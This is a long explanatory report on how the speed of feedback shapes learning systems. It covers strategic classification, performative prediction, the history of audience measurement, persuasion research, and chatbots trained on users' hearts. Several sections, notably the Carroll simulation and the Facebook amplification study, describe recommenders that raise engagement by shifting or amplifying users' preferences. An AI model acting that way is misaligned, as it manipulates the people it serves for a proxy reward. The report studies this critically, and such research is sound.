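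A simpler option is to predict the slow outcome from an early measurement of it, such as predicting 90-day retention from one-week retention. The experts said that more elaborate indexes often fail to beat this. In the headline example, one-week retention would point in the right direction, but the app would need 1.1 million readers per style to detect the difference. The clicks-based index would give a precise but wrong answer much sooner, and a company in a hurry may well trust it.

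The best way to build an index is to learn from past long experiments, where random assignment rules out differences such as free time. But a company needs at least as many of these experiments as the index has early measures, and few companies have enough. Hohnhold and colleagues had "extremely small data at Google", because each data point was a study lasting about three months.

Spotify uses early responses to recommend podcasts. Its target is how much someone engages with a show over the 60 days after a recommendation, so a new show has no complete results for two months. Zhang and colleagues train a model on the full 60-day histories of older shows. The model uses each day's listening to a new show to update its estimate of the 60-day result and the estimate's uncertainty. Thompson sampling then uses both to set how often Spotify recommends the show.

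The method's benefit depends on how well the early days predict the final result. If they don't predict it at all, the guarantee on regret is no better than for an ordinary algorithm with delayed feedback. In an A/B test at Spotify, the method did significantly better than an algorithm that didn't use the partial results, and it is now part of a recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people. The method assumes that new shows resemble old ones in how early listening leads to later listening, but unlike the algorithm of Vernade and colleagues, it doesn't require the early signal to determine the outcome.

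Optimizing a short-term measure can break its relationship with the long-term outcome it is meant to predict. One expert at the workshop described a company that finds that people active after 7 days are usually active after 60, and then starts sending everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it is no longer a good predictor of activity on day 60. An algorithm that searches thousands of variants for the highest predicted retention will tend to find tricks like this without anyone planning them. Rewarding the 60-day outcome itself would avoid this error, but it could also reward a system for changing what people want.

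Platforms can get some considered judgements sooner by asking for them. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop surveyed users about individual items, for example by asking whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer such surveys, so platforms train reward models on the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A platform that has never measured an outcome such as viewers' sleep doesn't have the data to train a model to predict it.

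## The relative speed of the system and the people it acts on

The people a system acts on also learn. Readers who have clicked on several misleading headlines grow more careful, video creators make more of whatever an algorithm promotes, and people's tastes change with what they see. If an app updates every hour, its audience is almost the same each time, but if it updates once a year, its audience has had months to adapt to the last version.

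### Why the slower side leads

Strategic classification is the study of people who change what a system observes about them to get a better result. A loan applicant may open extra credit cards to raise their credit score, and a creator may ask friends to like a new video as soon as it appears.

Theorists usually model the interaction between a system and the people it acts on as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The leader acts first, and the follower makes its best reply. In equilibrium, the leader has made the choice that is best for it given how the follower replies. Let θ be the system's rule, μ people's behaviour and L(μ, θ) the system's loss. A system that leads picks the θ that minimizes L(μ*(θ), θ), where μ*(θ) is people's best reply to θ. When people lead, they choose μ in anticipation of the system's best reply.

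Earlier work almost always treated the system as the leader. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, showed that the side that updates less often leads. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so its designers must plan for that reply. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers must plan for the filter's reply instead. Some ride-share drivers have led in this way by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

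A small case of their linear model shows why the order matters. Suppose a video platform scores each new video by multiplying its early likes by a weight θ. Likes count relative to the average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a video's true quality equals its honest likes plus some noise. Creators want high scores and can pad their likes by up to 2 units. The platform wants scores close to true quality. If every creator pads by μ, then, leaving out the noise,

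platform's loss = ½[(1 − θ)² + θ²μ²]

creators' gain = θμ.

The platform's best weight on likes is θ = 1/(1 + μ²), where μ is the amount of padding, so the weight falls as padding increases. When the platform leads, its weight is fixed and creators pad by the full 2 units. When creators lead, they know that padding will lower the weight, so their gain is μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1.

| Leader | Padding | Weight on likes | Creators' gain | Platform's loss |
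|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform (updates slowly) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Creators (platform updates quickly) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when the creators lead, because the creators hold back when they expect a quick reaction. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse under this order in a similar model that uses logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

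The benefit depends on creators acting together. When everyone pads by 1, a single creator who pads by 2 gains 1.0 instead of 0.5, because one video hardly affects the weight. If all creators do the same, the platform cuts the weight to 0.2 and the advantage disappears. The example also assumes that the platform can't make padding useless by subtracting the usual amount from every score.

A personalized feed reacts to each user separately, so one person can lead alone. A viewer might skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want fifty more like it, but only if she realizes that the feed will react. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people learn from experience until they do about as well as the best fixed behaviour would have done. Someone who swipes on impulse may never learn to do that well.

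### Retraining on people the model has changed

People can also change in response to a system without acting strategically. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the news app gives crime stories more space when it predicts a higher click rate for them, and the extra space makes readers more interested. The actual click rate is 3% plus half the predicted rate. If the model predicts 3%, the actual rate will be 4.5%. After retraining, it predicts 4.5% and the actual rate rises to 5.25%. Further rounds bring both rates closer to 6%. At 6% the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing, which makes the model performatively stable.

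Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far people's behaviour moves for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the model's loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes with the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the crime example, which uses squared error, β/γ is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance.

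Above the threshold, retraining may never settle. A traffic app that sent every driver down whichever road was clear last time would fill that road, then send everyone back to the other one.

A stable model is accurate about the people it has helped to shape, but another model may have a lower error. In a version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, half of an app's readers lean towards politics and choose a political story over a sports story 70% of the time, while the other half do so 30% of the time. The app fills each feed according to its predictions, which shifts how often readers choose politics by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75% for the politics readers, who then choose politics 75% of the time.

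An app that accounted for its own influence would predict 83%. That would be too high, because the politics readers would choose politics only 77% of the time. But the average squared error would still fall from 0.188 to 0.183, since readers with stronger leanings are easier to predict. So even a system optimized only for accuracy can reduce its error by making people more extreme.

### When people respond slowly

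In the settings discussed so far, people adjust fully before each retraining. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets people's response depend on their previous state as well as on the current model.

Slowness alone may only delay the result. If readers of crime stories move a tenth of the way towards their new click rate before each retraining, the app still ends up at 6%, but each round closes 5% of the remaining gap instead of half.

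Retraining can fail to converge when old effects persist and new ones add to them. In an example adapted from Brown and colleagues, the click rate is 3% plus ε times the prediction plus ε times the previous click rate, because reading crime stories becomes a habit. With this habit, retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2, rather than below 1. At ε = 0.6, the click rate would settle at 7.5% without the habit, but with it, each change is 1.2 times as large as the one before, until something outside the model stops the growth. Retraining less often wouldn't solve this, because even if the app waited for readers to settle, each extra point in its prediction would eventually add 1.5 points to the click rate.

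Brown and colleagues simulated a bank whose applicants belonged to three groups that reacted to its lending model at different speeds. When applicants reacted weakly or moderately, waiting for the slowest group before each retraining reduced the number of retrainings needed to reach stability. But whenever the model did stabilize, retraining every round got it there sooner. Under either schedule, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, so slower updates did little for people who were late to adapt.

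The best release schedule also depends on how strongly people react to the model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every response, with "lazy" deployment, which learns from many responses before each release. The review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that greedy deployment works especially well when the model has little effect on people, while lazy deployment converges faster when the effect is large.

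People's behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, find that these outside forces make it easier in one respect for retraining to converge. If they account for half of the data, retraining can still converge when the model's influence is twice as strong as it could otherwise be. But if the outside forces change quickly and unpredictably, each new model fits conditions that have already passed.

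### When changing people pays

Retraining changes people as a side effect. A system that optimizes for long-run results can have a reason to change them.

Suppose a reader clicks on five stories a day. If the app filled her feed with celebrity news, she would click on only four a day for 20 days, then acquire a taste for it and click on six. An app that optimizes each day's clicks would never make this change. The app would get 10 fewer clicks over 30 days, but 50 more over 90 days. Optimizing for clicks over 90 days instead of 30 therefore favors changing the reader's preferences, whether or not she would welcome it.

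Carroll and colleagues built this kind of incentive into the simulation in which recommenders pushed users' preferences towards a single point. They represented tastes as directions on a circle. Users whose tastes lay in some directions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

The researchers used three sets of preferences to value the items users chose: the users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers call preference changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts.

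| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by 31%, but the items had almost no value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty adds the second and third measures to the recommender's goal, with equal weight. It reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30% but produced the best results on both other measures. A system that can plan how to change people can use that ability to avoid changing them, if its goal includes a reason to.

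A company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues propose estimating them from past records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. A neural network estimates each person's current preferences, and an assumed formula converts the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training the network on actual choices improves its estimates. The company can then simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender before releasing it.

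In the researchers' tests, these estimates ranked penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly but could be far too optimistic. The estimate for one unpenalized recommender was 7.17 on the sum of the three measures, but the score was 3.36 when the researchers used the simulated users' true preferences. They also deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the results don't show how common such settings are. A random feed is also a debatable standard for natural change, because the penalty would count against a music service that helped a willing listener discover jazz.

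### Amplification on Facebook

A recommender can strengthen preferences without any long-term goal. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues model a system that shows people items matching its estimate of their tastes and updates the estimate from their reactions. Each recommendation slightly increases users' liking for items that suit them and slightly reduces their liking for other items. The system learns the stronger preference, recommends more of the same, and strengthens it again.

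They prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has no stable resting point. The estimated preferences grow stronger at every step, whatever the learning rate. In simulations, the range of items users saw narrowed less when updates were smaller. A type of content that made up one in 1,000 items still took a growing share of recommendations for users inclined to like it.

The researchers then ran a live test on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people for whom borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of the videos they saw in a week. For half of these people, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. After three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group, the treated group was seeing less of this content, and that group's likes, comments and other interactions had risen by up to 2%.

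Reducing the content therefore didn't lower engagement on Facebook, at least over three weeks. But the test measured what people saw and did, not what they wanted, so it can't show that their preferences had grown stronger before the reduction or weakened after it. The test also didn't change the learning rate, because doing so in a live system was impractical, so the evidence that slower learning reduces amplification comes only from the simulations.

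### Why slower feedback is not always safer

An app that learns from the next click will exploit impulses people already have, and it may strengthen them by accident. An app that learns from 90-day retention is rewarded more for avoiding content that people regret, much as long-run experiments led Google to show fewer ads. But readers may stay either because the app serves their interests or because it has changed them, and retention doesn't show which.

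The effect of slowing feedback therefore depends on how the company responds. If clicks reach the app a week late and it still optimizes for single clicks, the delay adds no incentive to change people. Training the app on retention instead would add one, and a rule against learning from immediate reactions could encourage companies to make that switch.

Training can reward a system for changing people without giving it enough information to learn how. One retention figure gives little information about which headlines affected a reader, so a system would need an enormous audience or a good model of how people change to learn a slow strategy from retention alone. Short-sighted learning is easier, so it is probably the more immediate danger. The danger from long-term training grows as companies get better at predicting slow outcomes.

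### How much recommenders change real people

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

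These effects are large for seven weeks, but they may be somewhat overestimated, as effects often are in tests with barely enough statistical power. By the sample-size rule, reliably detecting a difference of 4.7 points can take about 1,800 people per group, and the experiment had nearly 5,000 participants in total.

Switching the algorithm off did not produce an equal shift in the other direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that users kept following accounts they had begun to follow while the algorithm was on. The algorithm had therefore changed their chronological feeds too. The effect persists like the reading habit in the model of crime stories, except that X stores it in a list of accounts.

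It may also help explain an earlier null result. According to Bocconi University, when researchers working with Meta switched off Facebook's algorithm around the 2020 US election, people's political attitudes did not measurably change. If an algorithm's effects last after it is switched off, this kind of test will miss most of them. But the result would be the same if Facebook's algorithm had never affected those attitudes, and the two platforms differed in many other ways.

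Experiments on video recommendations have also found little effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. Showing people more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the experiments are good evidence against rapid conversion but weak evidence about months of use. Even an experiment with two groups of 4,500 people could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.06 standard deviations, three times the size of the larger effects in Facebook's study of emotional posts.

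None of these experiments varied how quickly the algorithm learned, so they can't show whether faster updates change people more. But the X experiment gives some idea of how quickly people change. Opinions on current issues moved within seven weeks, while party identification showed no detectable change. A recommender that updates every ten minutes would update about 7,000 times in that period, and its users' opinions would hardly move between updates.

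## Audience measurement in advertising, broadcasting and news

Advertisers and broadcasters learned from their audiences long before recommender systems existed. They counted coupons that came back by post, then watched panels of listeners in a studio, then put meters in people's homes. Editors at news sites could eventually see clicks as they arrived.

| Method | Delay | Responses | What producers changed |
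|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons and test letters, early 20th century | Weeks to months | About 1,000 people per letter | Letters, offers and selling plans |
| Program analyzer, 1940s | About a week until the next broadcast | 49 to 81 listeners per programme | Openings, songs and dialogue |
| Nielsen's film meters, 1950s | However long the film took to arrive by post and be read | About 700 television homes | Advertising budgets and schedules |
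| Nielsen's phone-line meters, 1970s | One day | About 1,700 homes | How long a weak series stayed on air |
| Newsroom dashboards, 2010s | Seconds | Every visitor | Headlines and positions on the page |
| Upworthy's tests, 2013–15 | Within the life of an article | About 3,800 views per headline | Headlines |

### Coupons and test letters

In his 1923 manual *Scientific Advertising*, the American copywriter Claude Hopkins explained how advertisers traced replies to the advertisement that produced them. They put a different code, or key, on the coupon in each version and counted the coupons readers sent back. One company selling a five-dollar article was paying 85 cents per reply. A second writer's advertisement brought replies at $14.20 each, and a third writer's at 41 cents. At 250,000 replies a year, the third advertisement saved $110,000 a year compared with the first.

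Hopkins judged advertisements by the cost of each customer rather than by replies, because some advertisements attracted many worthless replies. For products that people buy repeatedly, he advertised in four or five towns, often with a free sample, and waited to see whether people bought the product and kept buying it. Sales might take three months to repay the advertising costs.

One magazine publisher would test as many as 25 letters, each on 1,000 people, before mailing five million copies of the best. If 2% of people reply, a letter gets about 20 replies, with a standard error of more than four. Even if all 25 letters were equally good, the top one would get about 29 replies by chance. So the test couldn't separate similar letters, but it would reveal a failure as bad as the $14.20 advertisement. Newspapers later offered split runs, printing two versions of an advertisement in alternate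 copies. This was close to random assignment, and it made comparisons fairer than testing each version in a different town.

Slow testing could still achieve a lot. Hopkins tried more than 50 selling plans for one food company over five years, whereas an app that updates hourly makes 50 changes in about two days. The best plan cut the cost of selling by 75%, though Hopkins was promoting his own profession and doesn't rule out other causes, such as growing demand for the food. His agency also kept records of what worked, so new clients could benefit from tests that earlier clients had paid for.

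### The program analyzer

Radio producers wanted to know which parts of a programme people liked. Hollonquist and Suchman (1944), in *Radio Research 1942–1943*, describe a machine that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld built with Frank Stanton of the broadcaster CBS. Ten people at a time listened to a recorded programme, holding down a green button while they liked what they heard and a red one while they disliked it. Pens recorded the presses on a moving paper tape. An interviewer then put the tape on the wall and asked the listeners to explain their reactions. Stanton recalled in an oral history (Columbia University Libraries, *Frank Stanton*, 2006) that many participants struggled to say what they had liked, so it helped to show them the exact moment they had changed their minds.

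Small panels were useful because each listener supplied a lot of data. The researchers plotted reactions every six seconds, which gave 300 readings per person for a half-hour programme. When two groups of 40 heard the same variety show, their ratings of its parts had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.74 for two groups of 35 who heard a drama.

Producers could act on the results within a week. One serial mixed rural gossip and homespun philosophy with hymns and old songs. After tests showed that only religious listeners enjoyed the hymns, the producers replaced most of them with old songs, and the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.66 on a scale from −3.19 to 3.19. They later made the characters more youthful and less regional. The programme's audience rating more than doubled, but nobody broadcast an unchanged version for comparison, so the changes may not have caused the increase.

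Researchers also used the panels to learn how to keep people listening to advertisements. Listeners' approval fell fastest in the first second of a commercial if an announcer had warned that it was coming, and in the fifth second if there was no warning. Hollonquist and Suchman advised advertisers to give the main message immediately and to vary the position of commercials so that listeners couldn't anticipate them. A few dozen people in a studio were enough to discover this technique, which could remain useful for years.

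The button presses could be misleading, though, because listeners pressed red when a villain appeared, even if the villain was the reason they kept listening. The interviews usually revealed this, but a system that learns only from clicks has no interviews to correct such errors.

### From posted film to overnight ratings

Broadcasters and advertisers learned from ratings how many homes had tuned in. According to *Radio's Rulers*, surveys of radio listeners in several dozen American cities came out twice a month. The A. C. Nielsen Company began a rival service in 1942 with meters in 800 homes, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audimeter* describes. Technicians had to visit each home to collect a paper tape. From 1949 the meters recorded on film, which could be mailed to Nielsen's Chicago office.

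Meters also made the data more detailed. Hessler (2019) explains in *Television Ratings* that the meters recorded tuning minute by minute, all day, so broadcasters could study how audiences moved between programmes. But the samples were small. The trade magazine *Radio Age* reported that 38.9% of television homes, or 10.8 million, had tuned in to one NBC special. Nielsen based this figure on about 700 homes. Even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about a million homes either way.

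In 1959, *Broadcasting* reported on a new Nielsen meter that sent minute-by-minute readings from 270 New York homes directly to the company's offices. National ratings were daily by 1973, according to an EPFL summary of work by the media scholar Amanda Lotz. In *Chains of Gold*, Buzzard (1990) dates Nielsen's national instantaneous meter to 1974 and concludes that it shortened the lives of television series. Programmes had less time to find an audience, and networks more often rescheduled them or made last-minute changes to raise ratings.

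In 1987, Nielsen introduced people meters, which record who in the household is watching, in 2,000 homes. *Nielsen 'people meter' changed the TV ratings game 25 years ago* (Los Angeles Times) reports that networks found it harder to be patient with promising shows and gave more weight to viewers aged 18 to 49. By 2009, executives usually had ratings by 7 a.m. the next day, according to *Technical Problem Delays Nielsen's TV Ratings* (Daily Research News Online, 2009).

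These accounts suggest that faster ratings made networks less patient, but they don't isolate the effect of speed. According to Buzzard, networks in the same period had also taken control of scheduling from sponsors and begun selling short advertising slots whose price depended on ratings. Both changes would have made executives quicker to drop a weak programme.

Daily ratings also came from much the same homes each day. If a panel contained too many fans of westerns on Monday, it probably still did on Tuesday. If two programmes competing for the same hour had true ratings of 20 and 18, reliably telling which was more popular would take about 7,400 homes, more than four times as many as Nielsen had. Faster reports from the same panel let executives act sooner, sometimes on differences that were due to chance.

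Infrequent measurement had its own weakness because stations knew when it would happen and could prepare, much as spammers can prepare for a filter that rarely changes. Local stations relied on diaries that viewers filled in during a few "sweeps" months each year. Buzzard notes that some stations broadcast unusual programmes during sweeps to raise their ratings, and that networks scheduled miniseries then.

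Networks later argued for slower figures because same-day ratings missed much of the audience as more people recorded or streamed programmes. Next TV's *The TV Industry's Growing Wait Problem* describes CBS and other networks trying to shift attention to delayed viewing, even though journalists and analysts liked next-day numbers. Fox then became the first broadcast network to stop publishing same-day ratings, according to CinemaBlend's *Fox Is Making A Big Ratings Change, Get The Details*.

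### Dashboards in the newsroom

News sites no longer have to estimate their audience from a sample. Dashboards such as Chartbeat's show editors how many people are reading each article at that moment. In *The Traffic Factories* (2015), the sociologist Caitlin Petre describes her fieldwork at Chartbeat, Gawker Media and the New York Times. Gawker displayed traffic figures on large screens in its office, and writers found them compelling and stressful. The Times gave most reporters little access to such figures, and its editors used them more selectively.

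Angèle Christin's *Counting Clicks* (2018) compares news sites in New York and Paris that used the same analytics software. In New York, editors relied on the figures while many writers ignored them. In Paris, writers paid closer attention, partly because they saw clicks as a sign that their work mattered to the public. Fast data didn't produce the same behaviour in both cities. But the study observed a few newsrooms, and it can't show how the same newsroom would have behaved with slower data.

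*Clicks and Editorial Decisions* (2015), by Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim, comes closer to showing that clicks affect news coverage. Editors might write more about a popular story simply because it is important. To isolate the effect of clicks, Sen and Yildirim used rain and power cuts, which change how many people read the news online for reasons unrelated to a story's importance. In data from an Indian newspaper, they found that extra early clicks on a story led editors to expand their coverage of it. The study didn't compare fast click data with slow.

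### What Upworthy's tests found about negative words

Upworthy's editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, then chose a few to test. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and over 205 million views. They used a word list to count positive and negative words, then estimated how these words related to clicks among headlines for the same story. For a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

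These are relative changes. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one extra negative word adds roughly one click per 3,100 views. By the sample-size rule, detecting that difference in a single test would take about 2.1 million people per headline, but Upworthy's headlines averaged 3,800 views. An archive of thousands of tests can therefore reveal small general effects, like this one, that editors could hardly have learned from any single test.

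Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random, but its writers didn't choose words at random, so a headline containing "awful" may also be more specific or more dramatic. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they couldn't adjust for every such difference. The experiments therefore provide evidence that some headlines attracted more clicks, but the evidence that negative words were the reason is partly correlational.

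Some visitors weren't assigned headlines at random either. In *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, Aubin Le Quere, Ebersole and their co-authors report that a fault probably affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, between June 2013 and January 2014. They noticed that headlines in the same test had received unequal numbers of views. They suspect that a caching system, which stores copies of pages to load them faster, gave many visitors the same headline. The archive's creators had inspected the code and interviewed engineers before publishing the data, but they missed the problem (Upworthy Research Archive, 2024).

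Robertson and colleagues published before this correction. Their result is unlikely to be due to chance, since their estimate for negative words was 17 standard errors from zero and would still be about 15 after dropping a random 22% of the data. A systematic bias is harder to rule out without repeating the analysis on the unaffected tests. Because of the fault, Upworthy's editors also spent more than six months choosing headlines based on tests that may have been unreliable.

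Hopkins had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about negativity. In his experience, an advertisement that showed the happy result of using a product beat one that showed the problem by four to one. He gives no data for this, but both findings could be right, because Hopkins wanted sales and Upworthy was counting clicks. People may look at something alarming without wanting to buy from whoever showed it to them.

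### How much messages change minds

Getting someone's attention is easier than changing their mind. Lazarsfeld, who helped build the program analyzer, also helped establish the limited-effects tradition. For *The People's Choice* (1944), he, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential campaign. They found that the campaign mostly strengthened existing loyalties and that few voters switched sides.

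Randomized experiments now give stronger evidence. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones on door-to-door canvassing. The table gives the existing experiments' average effects on support for a candidate or ballot measure, in percentage points.

| Setting | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
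|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row means that contact near a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Canvassing experiments by Kalla and Broockman also found an average effect of zero. Kalla and Broockman argue that by this stage voters know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments on both sides, so another message adds little. In primaries and ballot measures, voters can't just follow a party label.

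The evidence on television is more limited. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), by Alan Gerber and colleagues, describes an experiment with Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign. The researchers randomly varied when and how heavily advertisements ran in different parts of the state, and surveyed voters daily. Kalla and Broockman put the immediate effect of the advertisements at 5.44 points and the later effect at −0.17. Most of the gain disappeared within about a week, although the later estimate is imprecise and consistent with a lasting gain of up to 2.6 points.

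A small average effect can hide a larger effect on the people who could have changed their minds. In *Persuasion* (2010), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow therefore compare studies using a persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = (difference in behaviour ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ (1 − share who would have acted anyway).

Suppose a programme reaches 50% of people in one group of towns and 10% in another, and a candidate gets 42% of the vote in the first group and 40% in the second. Dividing the 2-point difference in vote share by the 40-point difference in exposure gives 5%. Only the roughly 60% of people who wouldn't have voted for the candidate without the programme could be persuaded, so dividing 5% by 60% gives a persuasion rate of about 8%. A 2-point difference in vote share can therefore mean that about one in twelve persuadable viewers changed their vote.

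Some effects appear only after a delay. In experiments described in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield showed American soldiers a film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the soldiers' opinions had moved further after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland called this a sleeper effect. One explanation is that people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source but remember the message. A review by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) found that the effect occurs mainly under certain conditions, such as when people learn that the source is unreliable only after hearing a strong argument. The sleeper effect is real, but it is much more common for a message's influence to fade over time.

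### What fast measurement rewards

Fast measurement easily detects an effect that appears quickly and then fades. Suppose half of voters support a candidate. A single advertisement raises support by 5 points, and this effect halves every four days. Slanted coverage in a newspaper raises support by 0.1 points a week, but this effect lasts and accumulates. The sample-size rule gives the number of people a test would need in each group.

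| Time of measurement | Advertisement's effect | People needed | Slanted coverage's effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.2 points | 2,300 | 0.01 points | 200 million |
| 1 week | 1.5 points | 18,000 | 0.1 points | 4 million |
| 1 month | 0.03 points | 52 million | 0.4 points | 220,000 |
| 1 year | None | No number is enough | 5.2 points | 1,500 |

A system that measures opinions after a day would favour the advertisement and couldn't detect the effect of the coverage. After a year the coverage has the larger effect, but a valid test would have to keep similar people from seeing it for the whole year. Real people also talk to each other and read other newspapers, which would make the comparison less reliable.

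Testing also helps a campaign less when average effects are small. In the archive of political advertisements, persuasive effects varied by about half their average. If the same were true of contact near a general election, where the average effect is 0.13 points, the best of 100 messages would move opinion by about 0.29 points, or one voter in 340. Achieving even that would require identifying the best message perfectly, and confirming such a small effect would take about 470,000 people per group.

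This ceiling isn't fixed, because an average of zero can hide opposite reactions. A message that wins 2% of voters and loses another 2% has no effect on average, but a campaign could benefit by learning who reacts well and contacting only them. The labour organization Working America did something similar in 2016, as Kalla and Broockman describe in Good Authority. Early experiments showed which voters its canvassers persuaded and which they put off. Kalla and Broockman estimate that the organization gained many thousands of votes by changing whom it contacted.

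New kinds of message can also make larger effects possible. In the same article, Kalla and Broockman report that ordinary efforts to increase turnout raised it by about 0.2 percentage points on average, while those that used psychological techniques, such as social pressure or gratitude, raised it by about 2 points. This suggests that testing small variations on familiar messages could miss most of the possible gain. But the results come from separate experiments, so other differences may explain part of the gap, and getting people to vote is probably easier than getting them to change sides.

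### Persuasion by slow media

The most damaging propaganda campaigns of the twentieth century had no click data. A chapter on German propaganda in *Radio Research 1942–1943* analyses one wartime example. The government was collecting wool from civilians, which risked alarming them about the state of the war. German radio said the enemy had reported that machine guns had been placed on Berlin's Wilhelmsplatz to control unrest. Anyone crossing the square could see that there were none. The story encouraged people to ask whether the enemy was lying rather than whether morale was low. The chapter explains the technique but doesn't measure its effect.

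Economists have since measured the effects of some slow media by comparing places that could and couldn't receive a broadcast. Maja Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), found that radio helped the Nazis once they controlled it. Anti-Semitic radio propaganda was most effective where anti-Semitism was already strong and backfired where it was historically weak. David Yanagizawa-Drott, in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), attributed about a tenth of participation in the Rwandan genocide to one radio station's broadcasts. These comparisons are reliable only if, after statistical adjustments, places with good reception were otherwise similar to places without it.

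Harmful influence therefore does not require fast feedback. Propagandists could draw on old prejudices and techniques, repeat a message for years and suppress their rivals. Their success is compatible with the weak effects of campaign contact. Kalla and Broockman expect persuasion to fail when people hear competing messages, and a state that controls the radio can keep those messages off the air.

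Fast feedback helps someone without a monopoly or a good theory of persuasion find out what works on a particular audience. But so far it has mostly measured attention, not lasting changes in opinion.

A medium can also optimize for attention quickly while changing opinions slowly. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns where they hadn't, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Television channels had frequent measurements of what people watched, but no comparable measure of how each programme affected votes.

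## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on user reactions

Television networks could see from ratings which programmes were losing viewers, but people still had to write better ones. A chatbot's developer can use users' reactions to retrain the model that writes the replies, so feedback changes what the system produces as well as what it selects.

### From a heart to a changed model

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into training data.

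The researchers were looking for a reaction that correlated with long-term use, so they compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. People whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Hearts may not have caused anyone to stay, since people who already like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and come back more.

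About 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The researchers built a training set of one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at the usual rate takes about 100 million replies. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The researchers used these examples to train a reward model with eight billion parameters to predict the probability of a heart. Its AUC on later conversations was 85%.

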